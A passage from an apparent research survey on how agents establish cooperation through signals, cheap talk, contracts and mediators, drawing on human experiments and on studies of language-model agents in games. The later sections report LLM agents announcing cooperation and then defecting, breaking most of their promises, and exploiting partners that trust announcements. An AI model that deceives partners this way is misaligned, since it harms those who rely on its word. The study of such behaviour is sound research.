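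Let w be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's, and t the probability that a partner is trustworthy. For cooperation in round 1 to identify trustworthy agents, exploiters must prefer not to imitate it. An exploiter that cooperates in round 1 gives up w, and it gains 2 in round 2 if its partner is trustworthy. It will not imitate if w ≥ 2t. A trustworthy agent that cooperates gains w if its partner does too and loses w if it does not, and then gets 2 in round 2 if both are trustworthy. It will take the risk if w(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. When t is below 1/2, the signal therefore works for

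2t ≤ w ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

For t = 1/3, the first stakes should be between two thirds of the second stakes and twice the second stakes. For t = 1/10, they should be between 0.20 and 0.25 of the second stakes. Suitable first stakes exist at any positive level of trust, but at low levels the range is so narrow that an agent would need a very good estimate of t to choose stakes within it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, assigning each person a type and telling them the probability that their partner was trustworthy. As the model predicts, higher first stakes made cooperation a better signal. Trustworthy players made under 60% of the cooperative first moves when w was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2. Trustworthy pairs were most likely to cooperate in round 2 after intermediate first stakes, which the model also predicts. But when the chance of a trustworthy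 partner was one in three, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with w between 0.4 and 1. At least among people, reassurance succeeds much less often than the model predicts.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, ran a similar experiment without assigning types. They had 110 students play a total of 1,100 two-round prisoner's dilemmas, always with a new partner. In each round, a player could take x points or give the partner 3x. The values of x for the two rounds added up to 10, and the computer varied the split between them.

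| Share of stakes in round 2 | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

When the first round carried all the stakes, only 13% cooperated in it. Joint payoffs were highest, at 32.7 points, when the second round's stakes were one and a half to two times the first's. That was only slightly more than the 31.2 points earned with equal stakes, and full cooperation would have earned 60.

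Early cooperation was also a poor predictor of later cooperation. Among games in which both rounds were worth something, 232 began with both players cooperating. In round 2, both cooperated again in only 26 of these games, one player exploited the other in 79, and both defected in 127. Some of this defection occurred because round 2 was the last, so players had no future cooperation to protect. A purely self-interested player would always defect in round 2, and Andreoni and Samuelson assume in their explanation that many people like to return cooperation. Agents without this preference would need to keep interacting after the stakes rise to have a reason to cooperate.

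People seem to discover the value of starting small for themselves. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), both players proposed how to divide the stakes between two rounds, and the computer picked one proposal at random. In the 20-game sessions, the share of players who usually proposed smaller stakes in the first round rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In a 40-game session, it rose from 45% to 64%. Over the last ten of 20 games, pairs earned about 10% more than those in the original experiment, and about 19% more when 40–60% of the stakes were in the second round.

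The difference at similar stakes suggests that a proposal may itself be a signal. To check this, Andreoni and colleagues compared players who saw their partner's proposal selected with players whose own proposal was selected, and who therefore learned little about their partner's. Among players who had proposed fairly even stakes, seeing that their partner had also proposed them raised first-round cooperation by an estimated 22 percentage points in the last ten games. The effect was only marginally significant, and there was no difference across all the games.

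### Language models told to signal

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. The whole resource was worth 2, and each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. With two agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which earns each of them 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

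An agent that bids low in this auction makes a sacrifice, earning only 0.23 if it bids 0.1 while its partner stays at 0.5. The partner would earn 0.9 by matching the bid of 0.1, but 1.21 with its best reply, a bid of about 0.35. The agents therefore face much the same temptation as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that they can choose how far to lower their bids.

In one run, both agents started by bidding 0.5, then one dropped to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder earned 0.57, less than its partner but more than before. It wrote that its partner had not yet seen the low bid and would probably match it, so it stayed at 0.1. In all three ten-round trials that Yao and colleagues plot, the agents lowered their bids and ended close to the outcome with the highest joint payoff.

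The prompt told the agents to do almost all of this. It explained that everyone would gain if all lowered their bids by the same factor, set a low-bid state as the goal, and suggested bidding well below the Nash equilibrium "to signal your intent to cooperate". It also told them to match low bids and punish exploitation with a high bid, and suggested that they might want to hold the signal for one round. The trials show that the model can carry out a signalling strategy and interpret a partner's low bid when both sides have the same instructions, but not that it would think of the strategy itself or that the signal would persuade an agent with different instructions. They also provide little evidence about whether the signal is credible, because they did not include an exploiter that imitated it.

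The comparison prompts suggest that the instructions mattered. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise only the current round's payoff, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, with no advice on how, changed their actions very slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

A run of a second game looks more like the theory. In this game two producers choose quantities, and a larger total reduces both firms' margins. Both agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5. In round 2 one cut its output to 4, which raised its partner's payoff from 25 to 30 and lowered its own by only 4%, to 24, so it had in effect started small. In round 3 it cut again to 3.75, and its partner, having seen the first cut, cut to 4. By round 5 both were producing 3.75, the best joint outcome, and earning about 28 each. Yao and colleagues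 print the cooperative prompt only for the auction, so it is unclear how much prompting this run needed.

Cooperation weakened as the known end of the game approached. One agent raised its output in round 9 and played its best reply in round 10, much as a selfish imitator would in the model of Kreps and colleagues. In groups larger than two, agents learned to cooperate when they could see each other's individual actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though they needed only the total to calculate their payoffs. When agents can't trace a concession to a particular agent, they learn little from it about who is willing to cooperate.

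## When messages and promises carry information

Unlike a single cooperative move, a message can describe a whole plan, including how the sender will respond to a defection. The sender also loses nothing by sending it if the partner turns out to be unwilling to cooperate. But an exploiter can send the same message just as easily, so whether it is credible depends on the game the agents are about to play.

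### When a free message is credible

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for a message about the sender's own plans. The message is self-committing if the sender, expecting the receiver to believe it, would want to carry out the plan. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two friends want to eat together and one announces which restaurant she is driving to. Her message passes both tests because she wants to go there if he will, and she would gain nothing by sending him there if she were going somewhere else.

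In a single round of the running game, the message "I will cooperate" fails both tests, because every type of agent wants to be believed and none has a reason to keep its word. The partner would do better to defect even if it believed it.

Free talk can also convey facts about the sender. A job applicant who would be miserable in a job beyond her ability has no reason to overstate her ability, so, as Farrell and Rabin point out, she can be believed without an expensive diploma. If every applicant wants the better-paid job regardless of ability, the same claim conveys nothing about ability. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can still convey some information between these extremes. A sender that wants to exaggerate slightly cannot credibly report an exact figure, but it may be able to report a rough category truthfully, because claiming the next category up would exaggerate more than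 it wants. A partner might therefore believe an agent that says its costs are high or low, even if it would not believe an exact figure.

Even a credible message works only if the receiver takes it literally. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them meaningful. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. Language models also share a language, unlike reinforcement learners that exchange arbitrary symbols.

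Agreement is harder to reach through talk when two agents both want one but prefer different terms. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms that might enter a market with room for only one, and found that talk produced partial coordination. For example, suppose one arrangement gives A 2 and B 1, the other gives A 1 and B 2, and failing to match gives both 0. Without talk, each agent chooses its own favourite two thirds of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They match 44% of the time and earn 0.67 each on average. Suppose instead that each first announces a choice, and they follow the announcements if they match and otherwise play as before. In equilibrium, each announces its favourite with probability 0.8. They then match 62% of the time and earn 0.93 each on average, compared with 1.5 under perfect coordination.

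In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested a game of this kind in the laboratory and found that communication significantly increased equilibrium play. Farrell and Rabin note that messages from one player seemed to work much better than messages from both, since two announcements can conflict.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk may be useless even when a good equilibrium is available. His example is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets 9 by doing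 the same and only 8 by hunting rabbits. It is not self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises the speaker's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag conveys nothing about what the hunters will do.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. If δ is high enough, grim trigger is a best reply to itself, so a promise to cooperate conditionally is self-committing. But a constant defector also wants its partner to believe the promise, because being believed raises its total payoff from 5 to 7 at δ = 0.8. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that propose to restrict output. They add that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a defector worse off than if the firms had never begun to cooperate. The running game has no such punishment, because a defector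 can always secure 1 per round.

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of decisions matters. A sender that has already chosen its action will send whatever message gets the receiver to act in its favour. If it chooses after sending the message, it may reason that the receiver will probably believe the message, so it does better to do what it said.

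*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both ideas on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair marked their intended action on a slip of paper. Partners changed at random over ten rounds.

| Game and order of decisions | Senders who announced the cooperative action | Pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | n/a | 16% |
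| Stag hunt, message then action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then action | 79% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only 7 of the 71 senders who announced cooperation went on to cooperate, so a general reluctance to break a written promise cannot explain the stag hunt results. When senders acted first, results varied widely between groups of six, and the strictest statistical test showed no significant difference between these sessions and those without messages.

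An experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Charness discusses, gave Aumann more support. Both players sent messages. They announced the efficient action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without talk. When Charness repeated the game with the same payoffs but only one sender, 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome. The extra message may have caused the difference, though the participants and the medium also differed. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) models inexperienced players who reason only a few steps ahead. In two-player games with two actions and symmetric payoffs, one-way talk never makes these players less likely to reach an equilibrium, while two-way talk raises payoffs in some games and does harm in others.

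Aumann's argument is right about what a message proves, but it predicts people's behaviour poorly when the sender speaks before choosing. For AI agents, the important distinction is between ability and intention. An agent cannot show that it is patient enough to cooperate by sending a message that an impatient agent could send just as easily. But if its partner already believes it is patient enough, the agent can use such a message to indicate which of two equilibria to expect.

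### Talk before repeated play

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, treats talk as something that raises an agent's belief that its partner will cooperate conditionally. Let p be that belief. With the running game's payoffs, his condition for choosing grim trigger over constant defection is

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p),

which is the earlier belief calculation solved for δ. Andres assumes that players without communication have a belief of 0.5, and that communication raises it without making them certain. He uses 0.9 as an example. The table also shows what happens if the sucker's payoff S falls from 0 to −7.

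| Belief that the partner plays grim trigger | δ needed when S = 0 | δ needed when S = −7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, no talk | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, after talk | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1, certainty | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Talk therefore helps most when a player who cooperates alone loses a lot, provided the players believe what they are told. Andres tested the model by paying people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at δ = 0.75, varying S and whether they could communicate. Communication raised both cooperation and players' expectations of it. Changes in S still affected cooperation after players talked, which should not have happened if talk had removed all doubt. He also cites parallel experiments by Boczoń and colleagues, in which the benefit of communication faded once δ was so low that defection was the only equilibrium.

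*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that messages can increase cooperation between people and a machine. The researchers gave a reinforcement-learning algorithm a way to exchange messages and had it play repeated games with people. Messaging roughly doubled mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm, and the algorithm cooperated with people about as well as they did with one another. The algorithm based its messages on the strategy it was following at the time and had no separate way to say one thing and do another. A partner who knew this would have had good reason to believe its messages, but would not have had the same reason to believe an agent free to compose any message it liked.

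### What a costly message must cost

The earlier example, in which an agent gives up c points before play and its partner plays grim trigger only if it sees this, can be extended to other payoffs. An exploiter that pays gets T instead of P in the first round and P after that, so its gain is T − P before the cost. An agent that will cooperate gets R instead of P in every round, for an expected gain of (R − P)/(1 − δ). Only the cooperator has a reason to pay if

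T − P < c < (R − P)/(1 − δ).

This is the separating condition. In the running game at δ = 0.8, c must be between 2 and 5. If c is 3, the cooperator has a net gain of 2 points and the exploiter a net loss of 1.

A suitable cost exists only if the right-hand side exceeds the left, which rearranges to δ > (T − R)/(T − P). This is the grim-trigger condition again, so a costly message of this kind can work only when cooperation could last.

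The calculation changes if both agents must decide whether to pay before either knows what the other will do, and a willing agent cooperates only if both have paid. Let q be the probability that a partner is willing. An exploiter now expects to gain 2q and a cooperator 5q, so the payment must lie between 2q and 5q. At q = 0.5, that means between 1 and 2.5. The smallest payment that works is 40% of what the cooperator expects to gain, whatever q is. It would be only 10% at δ = 0.95 and 80% at δ = 0.6. Costly messages are therefore best suited to long relationships, where agents may already have less trouble cooperating.

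Whether a badge's price deters exploiters also depends on how many partners will accept the badge. If an agent can buy a badge once and show it to ten willing partners, an exploiter gains 20 points from it, so a price of 3 points would not deter it. An enforceable agreement avoids much of this waste by charging an agent only if it breaks the agreement.

### Free signals in evolving populations

Robson's secret handshake involves no payment, and some simple algebra shows why it fails in the running game. Let x be the share of agents that give the signal and cooperate only with others that give it, and let y be the share of imitators that give the signal and defect. The remaining agents don't signal and always defect. If agents meet at random for one round, their average payoffs are as follows.

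| Type | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Handshaker | 1 + x − y |
| Imitator | 1 + 2x |
| Silent defector | 1 |

An imitator always earns more than a handshaker, and when imitators outnumber handshakers, the handshakers earn less than silent defectors. A new signal can revive cooperation, as in the populations studied by Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, because its users treat the old imitators as strangers. The amount of cooperation then depends on how long imitators take to discover each new signal. Agents that can read and repeat any phrase they encounter would probably discover it quickly.

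Agents that fake cooperative signals do less damage when agents interact only with neighbours. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that either sent a free cooperative signal or stayed silent, then chose whether to help a partner. The eight possible strategies included false signalling. Agents usually copied neighbours that earned more, but sometimes switched to a random strategy. When each agent had about four neighbours, cooperators could form clusters, and cooperation was most common when about one update in a thousand was random. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without random switching and barely rose with it.

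Those simulations cover milder dilemmas than the running game. Song and colleagues averaged over cases in which the recipient gained at least 4.3 times what the helper gave up, compared with two times in the running game. They report that the benefit of random switching shrinks when the dilemma is severe.

*Cheap talk, reinforcement learning, and the emergence of cooperation* (Alexander, 2015) reports a similar result for agents that learn from their own payoffs. In a model of a social network, free signals led an initially uncooperative population to cooperate, provided that the learners also discounted past payoffs. Discounting plausibly helps because a learner that weighs all its experience equally adapts more and more slowly to changes in a signal's meaning. Both models depend on who meets whom, so they give little reason to expect the same result among strangers in an open marketplace.

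### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then submit their moves in secret, and their agreements are not binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built agents that could agree on joint plans. These agents did better than agents that could not negotiate, as long as everyone kept to the agreements. Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that broke their agreements when doing so benefited them, and these gained an advantage over the honest ones.

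Some agents stopped negotiating with a player that had broken an agreement, while others also tried to reduce its chances for the rest of the game. The second approach, active sanctioning, greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and communication stayed mostly truthful. Agents could still lie as easily as before, but a lie now had consequences later in the same game. Agents that meet only once would need another way to impose such consequences.

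### Whether language models keep their word

Language-model agents respond strongly to messages when a game gives them a reason to coordinate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a four-player stag hunt in which four different models never cooperated without messages. When each could broadcast a single word beforehand, cooperation rose to 96.7%.

In their second game, a social dilemma, four players contributed to a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. Players could also pay to punish one another.

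| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, talk made the agents contribute more but earn less, because those that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. At the higher multiplier, talk worked perfectly, but the game was no longer a dilemma, because a pool that is multiplied by four and split four ways gives each agent back everything it contributed.

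Some of the benefit of messages may have little to do with trust. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. They also cut the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Without messages, two of the models switched more than 90% of the time on average across the games, even though one of the games always rewards cooperating. For these two models, messages seem to have worked partly by stopping pointless switching.

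A single liar can undo most of this. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had one agent in the four-player stag hunt always announce "stag" and then hunt hare. The other agents' cooperation fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. In groups without a liar, it fell from 98% to 91%. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama agents usually kept trying to cooperate and earned 0.45, even though the group could not succeed with the liar in it. The liar gained nothing by lying, since hunting hare earned 3 whatever the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, self-interest alone would be enough to make an agent lie this way.

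*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models broke promises in six one-round games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models abandoned the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of the 20,428 broken promises that a judging model scored, the written reasoning showed little or no recognition that a promise was being broken.

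The 56.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often models betray a partner. Many deviations hurt nobody, and the researchers had assigned the announcements, so no model was breaking a promise it had chosen to make. Models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. The 38.4% rate is closer to what a prospective partner needs to know, and it is still too high to make a promise alone safe to rely on.

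*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the later experiment, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another. The rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where the rates were highest, over 90% of the breaks already appeared in the agents' private plans. The prompt had agents state separately what they would do and what they would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

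The diner's dilemma, one of the six games, shows that a break rate alone is a poor measure of cooperation. Five diners split a bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish earns a diner 3.8 more than ordering the cheap one, whatever the others order, but everyone gets 3 if all order cheap and only 2 if all order expensive. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

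Honesty did not bring cooperation either. When GPT-5.2 and Claude agents shared a table, nearly 90% of their first announcements were false promises to order cheap. By the fourth round, they were all truthfully announcing that they would order expensive. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their earnings stayed at 2 throughout. An agent that selects partners by how often they keep their word could therefore choose ones that truthfully announce they will defect.

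When different models played together, they also responded differently to announcements. Llama agents tended to order the cheap option when the others announced they would, as if the announcements were commitments. GPT-5.2 and Claude agents ordered the expensive option whatever Llama announced. A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing the others, lowered its payoff among the GPT-5.2 agents to 0.23.

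## Binding promises with contracts and mediators

The Llama agents did badly at the mixed tables because they relied on announcements that the other diners could ignore. An agent that makes a binding promise either lets a third party choose its move or agrees to pay if it defects. Its partner then doesn't have to guess how patient or honest it is, and the two can cooperate even in a single round.

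### A contract for the running game

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects on a cooperator pays it t points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Once t exceeds 1, A earns more by cooperating in both cases, so cooperating is the dominant action. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, work through the same game with 3 subtracted from every payoff and t = 1.5. In the running game, that payment leaves a lone defector and its partner with 1.5 each, and neither agent pays if both cooperate.

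The payment removes greed by taking away the defector's extra point, and fear by compensating the cooperator. When greed and fear differ, t must exceed the larger one to make cooperation dominant. With S at −7, for example, a t of 2 would remove greed but leave a lone cooperator with −5, so mutual defection would remain an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation.

Payments also let agents reach deals that they couldn't reach by only promising to act. Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in Cleanup, a simulated world where apples grow only if somebody clears pollution from a river. Cleaning earns nothing by itself, so no selfish agent would commit to it. But an agent that wants apples can offer to pay another for each square of river it cleans, which benefits both.

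### Why both agents must accept

The contract in the running game gives each agent 2 instead of 1, but takes effect only if both accept it. Each agent could instead bind itself, without the other's consent, to pay 1.5 if it defects alone, and the two promises together would form the same contract. However, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) showed that such unilateral offers can fail to produce efficient outcomes in some games, including the prisoner's dilemma, even when agents have complete information and contracting costs nothing.

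Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, gives an example with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Suppose B expects both agents to promise payments that would deter them from defecting. A can instead refuse all payments from B and offer B 1.5 for cooperating while A defects. Whatever B does, A now does better by defecting. B cooperates because it gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A keeps 2.5, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation. B has the same opportunity, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

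To buy B's cooperation this way, A must pay slightly more than B's fear, P − S. A gains if greed is larger than fear. In the running game the two are equal, so A would be left with slightly less than 2 and gain nothing. If T were 3.5, A could pay 1.1 and keep 2.4.

Yamada solves the problem by tying acceptance to the whole package, so that no payment takes effect unless both agents accept all of them. If A changes its offer, B can reject the package and both return to mutual defection. Letting agents refuse individual payments does not solve the problem, because the original arrangement works only if B accepts payments from a lone defector, and A's new offer is a payment of that kind. Yamada proves that accepting or rejecting payments as a package makes the efficient outcome possible even when agents can pay only out of what they earn in the game.

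People cooperate fairly often with unilateral offers, at least when fear is larger than greed. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, ran nine sessions of 16 people each with three prisoner's dilemmas of this kind. In six of the sessions, players first made binding offers to pay each other for cooperating, and they cooperated 43–68% of the time, depending on the game, compared with 11–18% in the sessions without offers. Cooperation was most likely when the two offers were identical. Penalties and rewards can differ in their effect, and Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, sorts prisoner's dilemmas into four classes by which of the two can induce cooperation.

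### Delegating the move to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's (2006) definition, the mediator reliably follows a plan fixed in advance but cannot stop agents from playing for themselves. Suppose the mediator's plan for the running game is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows A's payoffs.

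| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each agent earns most by delegating if the other delegates, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. Delegating also never earns an agent less than defecting. An agent that doubts its partner therefore risks nothing by delegating, but would risk a point by cooperating first as a signal. The defection clause is essential because if the mediator cooperated for every agent that delegated, a lone delegator would get 0 and its partner could earn 3 by defecting.

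Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because A earns 1 against a defector whether or not it delegates. Tewolde and colleagues note that the same is true of their version of contracts, in which everyone can reject the contract and defect.

A mediator works without payments, which helps when agents have nothing they can easily transfer. However, the agents must trust it to follow its plan, and they must let it choose their move without being able to override it, because otherwise they haven't committed to anything.

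Language models can often design mediators and contracts themselves. Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose a mediator or a contract, vote on the proposals, and play under the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80–89% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the partner did. Weaker models had more trouble using a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Contracts and mediators led to more cooperation than repetition or reputation in these tests, but Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that their success may depend on the proposal and voting procedure.

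### Contracts that language models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduced CT-Bench, a board game in which language models negotiate their own contracts. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that fails scores nothing.

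The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them each player could finish alone, on another 20 neither could, and on the remaining 40 only Red could. They told the models to act selfishly and gave them the best paths for both players, so that the results depended on bargaining rather than navigation.

Without a contract, a player could only promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves. When the partner reached a square of the agreed colour, the player could break its promise and refuse to pay. In the other versions, the players had up to eight turns before the first move to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

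- A tile contract in code lists the squares that each player will pay for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the negotiated terms into a structured record. If both players approve it, the chips change hands automatically.
- A tile contract in natural language consists of the negotiation itself. The judge rereads the conversation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- A points contract, also in code, transfers up to 20 points from a player that reaches the goal to its partner.

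Six models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves. The table gives averages over all boards and models.

| Contract | Share of best joint score | Both players finished | Coverage promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Tiles, in code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Tiles, in natural language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

The tile contract written in code helped mainly by replacing promises. Players made 38% fewer informal coverage deals with the contract, but they broke nearly as large a share of their remaining promises as they did without it. A version of the game in which players swapped chips as soon as they agreed supports this explanation, because the code contract raised the joint score there only from 81% to 84%.

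Points contracts did not force players to keep their promises but gave them a reason to. On some boards, one player controlled both squares next to the goal and could stop helping once its own path was secure. Points contracts reduced broken promises at these squares from 30% to 21%.

How much a contract helps depends on the partner. Without contracts, the share of broken promises ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers paired GPT-4.1 with each of these models on boards where neither player could finish alone. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points while Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5. With a tile contract in code, GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5 and Qwen-3-30B 65.2. Haiku kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and in that pairing the same contract lowered GPT-4.1's average from about 70 to about 60. An agent with good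 evidence that its partner keeps promises may therefore do better without a contract.

### Wording, judging and payment

On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished 46% of the time with a natural-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a tile contract in code. The judge does not seem to have caused the lower rate under natural-language contracts. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under these contracts, only 3 were mistakes, in which it confused a square with one nearby. But this check would not reveal moves that the judge wrongly refused to cover.

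The two kinds of tile contract were also about equally generous, each covering about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals. They agreed on 1.4 further deals per game when the contract was in code, but only 0.7 when it was in natural language. When players declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was in natural language and 74% if it was in code. They seem to have assumed that the contract covered all the squares they needed.

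Negotiators also get details wrong. In one game between two GPT-4.1 agents, Red offered a red chip for a blue square, and the players needed several more messages to correct the list. A structured record that both must approve gives them a last chance to catch such errors. A contract written in code works well when the agents can list the relevant events in advance and software can observe them. One written in natural language can cover events nobody foresaw, but someone must interpret it later, perhaps after the two sides disagree about what they meant.

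Whoever judges a breach must be able to tell which agent committed it. Suppose a judge charges a lone defector with probability r and wrongly charges a cooperator with probability e. Defecting on a cooperator still gains 1 point, but it now raises the expected payment by only (r − e)t. The contract therefore deters defection only if

(r − e)t > 1.

With r = 0.9 and e = 0.1, t must be above 1.25. If the judge cannot tell defectors from cooperators at all, r equals e and no payment is large enough.

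A payment also fails to deter an agent that cannot pay it. In CT-Bench, a player that lacked a chip it owed under a code contract immediately received a score of 0. An operator on an open marketplace may be unable to impose such a penalty on an agent that has spent its money or disappeared. Charness and colleagues cite property sales and construction, where a neutral third party holds a deposit in escrow. In the running game, each agent would deposit t before play and get it back by cooperating, so a cooperator would lose only the temporary use of its points.

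### How bargaining positions shape the terms

An enforceable contract can still be very unequal. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, contracts lead to the highest possible total reward, but the agent that proposes one takes the whole gain. In the running game, A could demand that B give it 1 point on signing. After both cooperate, A would have 3 points and B would have 1, the same as B would have earned without a contract.

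The CT-Bench negotiations show a milder form of this advantage. Red always spoke first, and it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards that put the players in equal positions. On boards where only Blue needed help, 39% of points contracts gave points to just one player. In one of these games, Red demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, promising Blue no points.

Information about the other player's situation helps the stronger side. On the same type of board, GPT-4.1 playing Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they could not. An agent in a weak position therefore has a reason to hide or lie about how badly it needs a deal. In the game with the mistaken red chip, Blue repeatedly threatened to finish alone, though neither player could on that board.

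Tile contracts were more even. On boards where only Blue needed help, 49% of the tile contracts written in code assigned each player the same number of squares. The contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Only 6% of these boards ended with both players doing better than they could have without interacting, so a more capable Red might have refused many of the contracts or demanded more for its help.

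### Races to commit first

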